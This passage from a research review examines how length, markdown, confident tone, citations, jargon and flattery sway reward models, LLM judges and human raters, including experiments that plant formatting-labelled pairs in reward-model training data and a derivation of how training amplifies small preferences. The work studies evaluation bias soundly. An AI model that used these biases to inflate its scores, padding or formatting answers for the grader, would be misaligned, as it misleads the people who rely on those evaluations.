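| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Each additional 200 words or so added less entropy than the last, and the win rate fell at the end even though entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent. The final drop of 4.2 points is close to the margin of error, so the evidence that the gains level off is stronger than the evidence that they reverse.

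The split between information and desirability is hard to test, because a longer answer's win can be credited to information and its loss blamed on lower desirability. Measuring entropy separately helps, but entropy doesn't distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Answers full of unrelated detail had about as much entropy as the ordinary answers. GPT-4 also wrote most of these versions from scratch, so a detailed answer may also have been more accurate or better organised.

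Hu and colleagues also compared answers of similar length, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts for length afterwards with a regression. For each question they prepared five reference answers, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and compared a model's answer with the reference in the same range. They used this to examine direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training lengthened the average answer of the 70-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model from 184 to 267 words. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual references and by 7.0 points against length-matched ones. For two smaller versions, the gains shrank from 4.7 to 3.2 points and from 6.5 to 5.1. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching. The part that disappeared may include some real benefit, because a longer reference also contains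 more information.

### Reward models that turned against wordiness

Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score the concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. These scores reflect any value the extra information added, as well as the effect of length. Reber and colleagues used double rewriting and got much smaller estimates of the effect of length.

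The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on school mathematics even had the opposite preference. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the wordy correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
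| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It reached 83.7% accuracy only because it favored longer answers in a comparison where the correct answer was always longer. If the incorrect answers had been longer, the same preference would probably have pushed its accuracy well below 50%.

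The four newer models can spot the correct answer, but wordiness gets in the way. New mistakes in the wordy versions could also explain the models' lower accuracy on them. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote those versions, with instructions to explain every step and add context, and it could easily have made an error in 477 words. A further experiment makes this explanation less likely. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal representations of wordy and concise correct answers, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that component before scoring. AllenAI's accuracy on wordy answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones barely changed, from 81.2% to 81.9%. If the component had mainly carried information about mistakes, removing it should have made the model worse at judging concise answers too.

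### How longer explanations affect people

People who can't check an answer may take a long explanation as a sign that the answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 179 participants, who estimated the probability that a language model's answers were right. The answer to each question stayed the same, but the explanation varied in length and expressed confidence, with three levels of each in every combination. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

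Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence as if they did not. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no difference between the two. In signal detection terms, longer explanations lowered the threshold for believing an answer without changing sensitivity.

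The long explanations also gave more reasons, so this is an effect of fuller explanation, not of padding. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to assess those reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed with it, they were right less often than the model. Experts might have used the extra text to find mistakes.

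In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals whether a model's reasoning on critical-thinking questions was correct, using short, medium and long explanations. Participants rejected incorrect reasoning an estimated 54% of the time when the explanation was medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. They accepted correct reasoning 71% to 81% of the time, with little difference between lengths.

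This is weak evidence for an ideal length. Friedman and colleagues compared explanations of different questions, not longer and shorter versions of the same explanation. Only seven of the 15 explanations were wrong, an average of two or three for each length, so one or two unusually tricky questions could have produced the whole pattern. The 95% intervals for medium and long explanations also overlap, at 36% to 71% and 17% to 49%. The "long" explanations were no more than 150 words, so the study didn't test the much longer answers chatbots often give.

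Controlling for length in a regression after the experiment doesn't solve the problem either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant that contextualised its answers for the user wrote 21 more words per answer. Length did not predict how far people's confidence shifted, but the effect of contextualisation alone was no longer significant once length was added to the model. Because contextualising an answer also lengthened it, the regression could not separate the two effects.

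Length is most likely to have a positive effect of its own when the evaluator can't assess the content well. DeBERTa's judgments of the mathematics were guesses that depended heavily on length, and non-experts trusted longer explanations that they couldn't check. Weak judgment can't fully explain the effect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every cut answer and still preferred padding. The effect is negative for repeated text and for wordy solutions scored by the newer reward models. When the added words contain relevant information, both people and LLM judges usually prefer the longer answer, and up to several hundred words they do so mostly because of its substance.

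## Markdown headers, bullet lists and bold text

Markup is the easiest style feature to change without touching the substance, because a script can delete the symbols and keep every word. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with markdown and then produce a copy of each without the symbols. Software checked that no markup remained in the copies, and a manual check of 50 pairs found no change in content.

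This works well for bold text but less well for lists, because converting between lists and prose means rewriting sentences. Prose connects its points with words such as "because" and "however", which lists tend to leave out. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a model write the content of web pages as both structured text and prose, with the same facts and similar lengths. Only 36% of the sentences in the structured versions appeared word for word in the prose.

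Converting an answer's format can also remove content. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 preferred an answer about the last word ever spoken only after it gained bold text and numbered items. The formatted version also dropped a sentence explaining that the scientist who says "Oops" has realised too late what an experiment has done.

Deleting only a heading's hash signs leaves a short title on its own line, which still divides the text, but deleting the whole line removes words.

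### Removing bold and lists from finished answers

Zhang and colleagues ran the first broad removal test in 2024, with 200 pairs for each pattern and seven evaluators. They started from answers that already had the pattern, so their results measure its effect where a model chose to use it, and not the effect of adding it elsewhere. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win:

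| Evaluator | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% |

GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 160 pairs and the plain one in 2, and called the other 38 ties. Its figure for lists is less certain because the paper's main results conflict with its detailed counts of 89 wins, 106 ties and 5 losses, which give 71% if each tie counts as half a win. On those counts, GPT-4 Turbo called just over half the pairs ties but almost always favoured the list when it chose. The figures for Zephyr also conflict, with 50% for lists in the main results and 82% in the detailed ones.

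Preferences for markdown varied by evaluator and by type of formatting. ArmoRM nearly always preferred bold but showed no preference for or against lists. Zephyr chose bold in only 75 of 200 pairs, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Training that weakens one formatting preference can also strengthen another. OffsetBias trained FsfairX further on data meant to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. The model's preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

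### Markdown's share of the style effect in reward models

Some RM-Bench comparisons pair a detailed right answer in plain text with a detailed wrong answer, either in plain text or with markdown. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on English preference data and another on multilingual data. On these comparisons, the English model picked the right answer 83.3% of the time when both answers were plain and 75.8% when the wrong one had markdown. The multilingual model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.8%.

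Length had a much larger effect on the English model. When the right answer was concise, replacing a concise wrong answer with a detailed one cut accuracy by 24.8 points. Both comparisons are imperfect because RM-Bench's plain and concise versions probably leave out some content.

Sun and colleagues measured markdown's contribution by examining the reward model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features, to find the features that responded most consistently to markup in their 500 pairs. Most were in the early layers, which process the text close to its original form. One became active at the double asterisks around bold words, whatever the passage was about.

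They then switched off the ten strongest features in six reward models and retested the models on RM-Bench. Average accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.5% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 88.1% to 83.0% when the right answer did. The gap between these accuracies shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 30% of it depended on these features. The rest could come from length or markdown signals that the researchers left on. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell by only 1 point, which suggests the features carried little information about correctness.

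### Markdown against prose

Soumik tested the whole package, with 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the same content as markdown and as plain prose. The table gives signed bias scores averaged over both orders, with positive scores favouring markdown:

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
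| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

With 50 pairs, GPT-4o's overall score is too close to zero to establish a preference either way. The average may also combine opposite preferences, since GPT-4o leaned towards markdown for mathematics and towards prose for creative writing. With only ten questions per topic, these figures are rough, but all five judges favoured markdown less in creative writing than in factual answers. Their judgments may depend partly on how well the structure suits the content.

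Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict weakened the preference but didn't remove it. Gemini Pro's score fell from +0.76 to +0.60 and Claude's from +0.68 to +0.49. Adding marking criteria and judging each pair in both orders raised the scores again, to +0.74 for Gemini Pro and +0.73 for Claude, slightly above Claude's original +0.68.

#### Two human readers

Soumik also had two people judge 30 of the same pairs. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

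| Reader or judge | Markdown | Prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Second person | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 12 | 2 |

The human readers chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that those four are biased because human readers don't share their preference. The simple percentages understate Llama's preference for markdown, since it declared seven ties and chose prose only once. If each tie counts as half a choice for markdown, Llama's rate is 85% and GPT-4o's is 57%, the same as the human average.

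Two people, one of them the study's author, are far too few to represent readers in general. Soumik gives a margin of error of about 13 points, but this treats the 60 verdicts as independent and ignores differences between people. An estimate of the average reader's preference has to be based on two observations, 63% and 50%. The standard error of their mean is 6.7 points, and with two observations the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors, or about 85 points, either way, so it covers every possible rate from 0% to 100%.

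The two readers also agreed on only 16 of the 30 pairs, when chance would produce about 15. They may have had different tastes, or found the versions so similar that they chose almost at random. Neither came close to Gemini Pro's 29 out of 30, so at least some readers don't share its preference.

Soumik's experiment appears to be the only one to have shown people matched markdown and prose versions, so how readers respond to markdown is still largely unknown. The participants saw rendered bold type and indented bullets, whereas a language model receives asterisks and dashes as text. A larger study could show some readers the rendered version and others the raw symbols, to separate the value of the layout from reactions to the symbols.

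### Newer judges and single elements

Soumik's experiments ran between April and June 2025, and the judges are now old. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 with a much smaller change. The two versions of each answer were identical except for a dash at the start of one, and the judge had to say which was more faithful to a source text. For Turkish answers, the judges chose the version with the dash this often:

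| Judge | Answers of one or two words | Answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 0% |

These results can't establish which judges prefer bullets, because Ballı always showed the versions in the same order. A judge forced to choose between nearly identical texts may always pick the same position, so Gemini's 0% could reflect a preference against the dash or a preference for one position. The short and long answers also came from different models, and a software setting had cut the short ones off after five tokens. But a bullet before a single passage doesn't organise it, so a consistent preference across both orders would be good evidence that a judge was reacting to the mark itself.

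Selvam and Ghosh tested list layout more carefully with GPT-5.4, although the model chose which web pages to cite rather than which answer was better. A script turned the prose version of a page into a list, with one sentence per row and every word in its original order. Across 113 pairs of competing pages, the list layout raised the chance that the model cited the page by 6.7 percentage points. The increase did not appear in a subset of 30 groups of related questions, where the change was −1.7 points in the first run and −8.3 in a repeat.

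The fully restructured pages, with headings, lists or tables, had a steadier effect. They received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose pages (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). The same subset gave almost identical results in both runs. Since the list layout alone had no stable effect, the gain may depend on the headings, the reworded sentences or the combination.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of headings. Zhang and colleagues did not include headings among their patterns, and Soumik's pairs and RM-Bench change several kinds of markup at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* asks its rewriter for mathematical typesetting, clear structure and step labels together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) finds that headings correlate with winning votes on a French comparison site, but it analyzes existing answers rather than controlled rewrites.

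A factorial design could separate the effects of headings, lists and bold by using eight versions of each answer, one for every combination of the three. A ninth version, with the headings as plain title lines without hash signs, would show whether evaluators respond to the hash signs or to the titles.

### How few examples create a preference

Zhang and colleagues also studied where such preferences come from. They started with about 71,600 preference pairs from a public dataset called UltraFeedback, after removing examples that contained the patterns. Then they added pairs of answers that differed only in bold text or only in a list, always labelling the formatted version as the winner. They trained a separate reward model on each mixture and tested it on the removal pairs:

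| Added pairs | Share of the original data | Prefers bold, after adding bold pairs | Prefers lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | Not tested | 79.5% |

So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting. The reward model can predict the winner only by scoring formatted answers higher, and the filtered data has no pairs in which a plain answer beats a formatted one, so nothing offsets the higher score. In ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose, the same 500 pairs would probably have less influence.

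Ordinary data can create the preference without any planted pairs. A reward model trained on the unfiltered UltraFeedback pairs chose bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Deleting every pair that contained either pattern lowered these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%, but it discarded 57% of the data. Accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

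Zhang and colleagues got better results by splitting the score into two parts, training one to follow the number of bold words and list items and the other to be unrelated to those counts. This brought the rates to 50.5% and 53.0%, and accuracy on the same chat questions was 72.8%.

### How training amplifies a small preference

When developers train a language model against a reward model, even a slight preference for formatting can change how the language model writes. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi$ the trained one, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

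$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$. Now compare a bold version $y_1$ with a plain version $y_0$ of the same answer, and suppose bold adds $b$ to the score. Then

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_0\mid x)}\times e^{b/\lambda}.$$

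A bonus of 0.2 corresponds to a win rate of only 55%, but with a penalty of 0.1 it multiplies the odds of writing the bold version by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the original model chose bold over plain 10% of the time, the trained model would choose it 45% of the time. Some developers then repeat the process starting from the trained model, so the penalty no longer holds it near the original. A second round would raise the rate to 86% and a third to 98%. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal solution, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the size of the change.

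Zhang and colleagues observed the same pattern in practice. They used a reward model with planted preferences for both bold and lists, which chose bold 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. One language model learned from it by direct preference optimisation on a single batch of answers, and another in three rounds with fresh answers each time. A third used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also keeps generating new answers during training. All three used the same number of scores from the reward model:

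| Language model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| One batch | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Fresh answers let the language model build on formatting it has already learned to use. The comparison doesn't include a model trained against a neutral reward model, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the planted preferences. In a related experiment, training against a reward model without planted pairs also increased the use of bold and lists.

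Formatting can become more common even without training. Zhang and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model with both planted preferences scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Wang and colleagues' two reward models show how hard it is to attribute such growth to formatting alone. They used each to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then counted the markdown in its answers to 500 difficult prompts:

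| Average per answer | Characters | Headings | Bold markers | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Trained with the English reward model | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 |
| Trained with the multilingual reward model | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

With the English reward model, the answers became more than three times as long, which accounts for most of the growth in bold text and all of the growth in lists. Per 1,000 characters, bold markers rose only from 1.8 to 2.0, and list items fell from 3.4 to 2.3. Headings rose from 0.2 to 0.9, but they came with new material. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, for example, the trained model also added a guide to the notation, software recommendations and tips on composing. The reward model may have favoured these extra sections rather than their headings.

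Markdown had less effect on the multilingual reward model than on the English one, and the multilingual model led to much less of it, even though its preference data favored markdown more strongly. In that data, the preferred answers had 3.6 times as many headings and 77% more bold markers than the rejected ones, larger gaps than in any of the English subsets. The gap in length was smaller, at 3.6% compared with 9% to 19% in the English subsets, so the English model may have learned to reward long answers and, with them, much of the markdown.

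## Confident tone, citations and jargon

Rewording an answer to sound more confident can change what it claims, as when "may help" becomes "will help". An experiment on tone therefore has to check whether the reworded answers are still as accurate as the originals.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of language models' answers using instructions that the raters never saw. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, either with no extra instruction or with one of four. These told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it barely knew the topic; to be authoritative and persuasive; to use simple words, as if for a child; or to use complex technical language. One group of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 answers for overall quality, a second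 marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was.

The models wrote each answer from scratch, so an instruction could change much more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. A refusal makes few claims that could be false, so counting refusals would make the cautious answers look more accurate than they are. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis. The remaining cautious answers may be replies to easier requests, but including the refusals did not significantly change the conclusions.

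Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers and 2.2% of the assertive ones. Assertive answers might really contain fewer errors, or crowdworkers might miss more of them. Only an estimate of the true error rate can separate these explanations, so the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out refusals, and the published percentages correspond to the counts in brackets:

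| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% (12 of 59) |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% (14 of 57) |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% (15 of 60) |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% (11 of 59) |

The researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers less than a third as often. If all the marked errors were real, the crowdworkers caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers, about a fifth in ordinary answers and about one in eleven in assertive ones. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but checking takes time, and a confident answer may not seem to need it.

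The small number of expert labels limits this result. Crowdworkers found errors less often than the researchers did, by 5 points for cautious answers and 22 points for assertive ones. These gaps differ by about 17 points, with a margin of error of roughly 15. The gaps for assertive and ordinary answers differ by only 6 points, well within the margin of error. The researchers also knew their hypothesis and could recognize each answer's tone as they checked it, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

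Complex language did not hide errors in the same way. Crowdworkers marked errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that the same model had written to a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but they should have been as factually accurate as usual. Crowdworkers still rated them as less accurate, which suggests that a poor overall impression lowered the ratings. A confident tone could raise accuracy ratings by improving that impression.

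More assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assured, so the correlation doesn't show that tone raised the scores. Llama 2, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training rewards assertiveness, because the models also differed in many other ways.

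### Sarcasm and LLM judges

Tone can affect an LLM judge's scores even more strongly. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers in four ways and measured how much its score fell on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and also did three of the rewrites, with instructions not to change the meaning. Repetitive vocabulary lowered the score by 8% of its original value, shortening by 63%, and a sarcastic, jeering tone by 96%. In the fourth version, the researchers made one important fact in each answer wrong, which lowered the score by only 13%.

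The changes differ too much in size for these figures to show that the judge weighs tone more heavily than correctness. One answer was a long guide to building a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDFs. The sarcastic version mocked the reader in nearly every line, while the wrong version reversed a single line of advice about preparing the data. The judge's instructions also called for a friendly tone, so penalising sarcasm was part of its task.

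A milder change of tone had almost no effect in a different setting, where the judge scored each answer alone instead of comparing it with a politer one. Xu and colleagues had a model add exasperated, emotional language to answers, changing "moss" to "wretched, damp moss", for example. The average score from the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, fell by 0.07 on a ten-point scale.

### When references help and when they hurt

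In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and four co-workers found that invented references sway LLM judges. Feuer and colleagues call this authority bias, in which judges treat references as evidence of quality, relevant or not, and then tried to exploit it to raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto.

Their first method sorted the questions into 11 broad subjects, such as web development, and added real references on the subject to the end of each answer. Their second method collected five to seven references related to GPT-4's own answer to the question and spread them through the text in a formal citation style. The score fell by 49% with the first method and 48% with the second, and GPT-4o-mini, again the judge, often called the citations unnecessary. Feuer and colleagues report only these relative losses, so the absolute drop could be small if the model's original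 score was low.

Differences in the number and relevance of the references probably explain much of the conflict. A list of general reading on web development does little to support a particular piece of code, and the benchmark's judge has instructions to prefer concise answers. Feuer and colleagues therefore tested a crude way to raise a score, and their result doesn't rule out an effect from one plausible, well-placed citation.

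Xu and colleagues had a model insert an invented academic citation into each answer. Llama-3.1-8B's mean score barely changed, going from 5.84 to 5.86. Scores rose by 0.21 on questions about medical research but fell by 0.16 on social reasoning puzzles, where a citation looks out of place. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the gain in medicine is more certain than the loss on puzzles.

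Pointing out that citations were missing had a much larger effect. When Xu and colleagues inserted "[citation needed]" after claims and added a note that no source supported them, the average score fell by 0.79, and by 1.25 on the medical questions. The original answers had no citations either, so the judge penalised a lack of sources mainly when the text pointed it out.

The effect of citations also depends on the judge. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, a model removed citations from the better of two answers and added invented ones to the worse answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then got about 3% of its 321 originally correct verdicts wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, got 28% of its originally correct verdicts wrong, and Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge, got 62.5% wrong.

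The best evidence about people comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which links to sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Because all the links were relevant, the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted irrelevant ones just as much. Testing that would require a third version of each answer, with links to real but irrelevant pages.

### Jargon, flattery and vagueness

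Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how models and people judge jargon, flattery, vagueness, length and list structure. GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each feature and turned each answer into a pair by double rewriting. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research.

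Three people chose between the two versions in each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. Four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated the same pairs. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a model prefers the version with more of the feature in pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority does. Otherwise, each is 0. The two measures are

$$\text{skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i,\qquad \text{disagreement}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-h_i|.$$

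Across the five features, models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They agreed most on list structure, where the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, people did so about as often, and the two disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

The reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, a signed bias score of −0.05, so they did not prefer it overall. Bharadwaj and colleagues still call this a bias because they judge the models against human preferences, and people chose jargon only 20.9% of the time.

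That difference in overall taste explains only part of the disagreement. If $s$ is the model's skew, $h$ the human skew and $b$ the share of pairs in which both chose jargon, then

$$\text{disagreement}=s+h-2b.$$

If the reward models had chosen jargon in every pair where people did, $b$, the share of pairs in which both chose jargon, would be 20.9%, and the two would have disagreed in 26.6% of pairs. They disagreed in more than 50%, so $b$ must be below 9.2%. If each had chosen jargon at the same overall rate but independently of the other, $b$ would be 9.9%. The reward models were therefore no better than chance at identifying the answers in which people liked jargon.

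#### How firm the human verdicts were

The people often disagreed with each other too. The published agreement rates correspond to these numbers of unanimous votes, after leaving out ties and three-way splits:

| Feature | Unanimous votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 56 of 98 | 57% |
| List structure | 40 of 95 | 42% |
| Jargon | 29 of 91 | 32% |
| Flattery | 19 of 85 | 22% |
| Length | 14 of 89 | 16% |

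Three people choosing at random between two versions would all agree 25% of the time. For flattery and length, a different three people might well have reached a different majority, so a model's disagreement with the majority on any single pair is weak evidence about the model. The overall rates are more informative. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the LLM judges did so roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

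The researchers cast the seemingly firm votes on vagueness themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They regarded vagueness as a flaw and could probably recognise the vague version. The rewrites also changed the substance, because GPT-4o had to make an answer vague by mentioning more aspects of the topic in less detail, and make it less vague by explaining one aspect in depth. In the published example, the vague version also turned continuous prose into a list of eight labelled points. Reward models that chose lists so often may have been responding partly to the layout.

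The jargon pairs compare two extremes. One instruction asked for advanced terms to suit a technical audience, and the other for common words a non-expert would understand. The questions were single sentences from a public website, so many readers would reasonably prefer the simpler version. People might respond differently to an accurate technical term in an answer for specialists.

The result for jargon is different in ordinary preference data. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two used it. Technical answers may also be more expert, so people may have chosen them for their expertise.

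Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this with additional training pairs. They took answers that had lost in the original data, had GPT-4o add one of the five features, and kept the altered answers labelled as losers. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 17 points for jargon (95% interval 3 to 31) and by 23 points for vagueness. It rose by 4 to 5 points for flattery and lists, which is within the margin of error. The training pairs came from the same rewriting prompts as the test pairs, so the reward models may have learned to penalise GPT-4o's particular way of adding jargon.

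Adding only a few scholarly terms has a much smaller effect. Xu and colleagues had a model insert neutral ones, describing moss and trees, for example, as "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". The average score Llama-3.1-8B gave rose by 0.17 out of 10.

### Results across 18 judges

Zhou and colleagues tested other features the same way they tested citations, with 18 judges in all. The table covers seven of those judges and shows the percentage of their originally correct verdicts that became wrong. "Extra detail" means added specifics such as numbers and complex terms, so it is the closest of these features to jargon.

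| Judge | Assertive tone | Citations | Flattery | Emotional tone | Extra detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 22.3 | 45.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 68.4 | 62.5 | 45.4 | 51.4 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 9.0 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
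| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The benchmark appeared in 2026, but these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the last five resist most of these features fairly well. Flattery has the largest effect on four of them. Attractive formatting misled the same five judges 12% to 22% of the time, more often than any feature in the table did, except for flattery in the case of o4-mini.

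The lowest rates may again be little more than noise from the rewriting. Across all twelve tests, which also cover features such as position and the author's stated gender, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong and 291 wrong ones became correct. Its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. The evidence of bias is much stronger for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because far more of its verdicts changed for the worse (1,087) than for the better (118). Its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

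### Tracing a biased score inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for these reactions inside three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Each layer of a model represents the input text as a vector, or long list of numbers. For pairs in which an added cue had moved the score by at least two points, the researchers subtracted the original answer's vector from the altered answer's vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the differences for each kind of cue lay mostly along three to five directions.

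They then tested whether these directions could change scores without any change to the text. If $h$ is the model's vector at one layer and $v$ is the direction linked to a cue, they replaced $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

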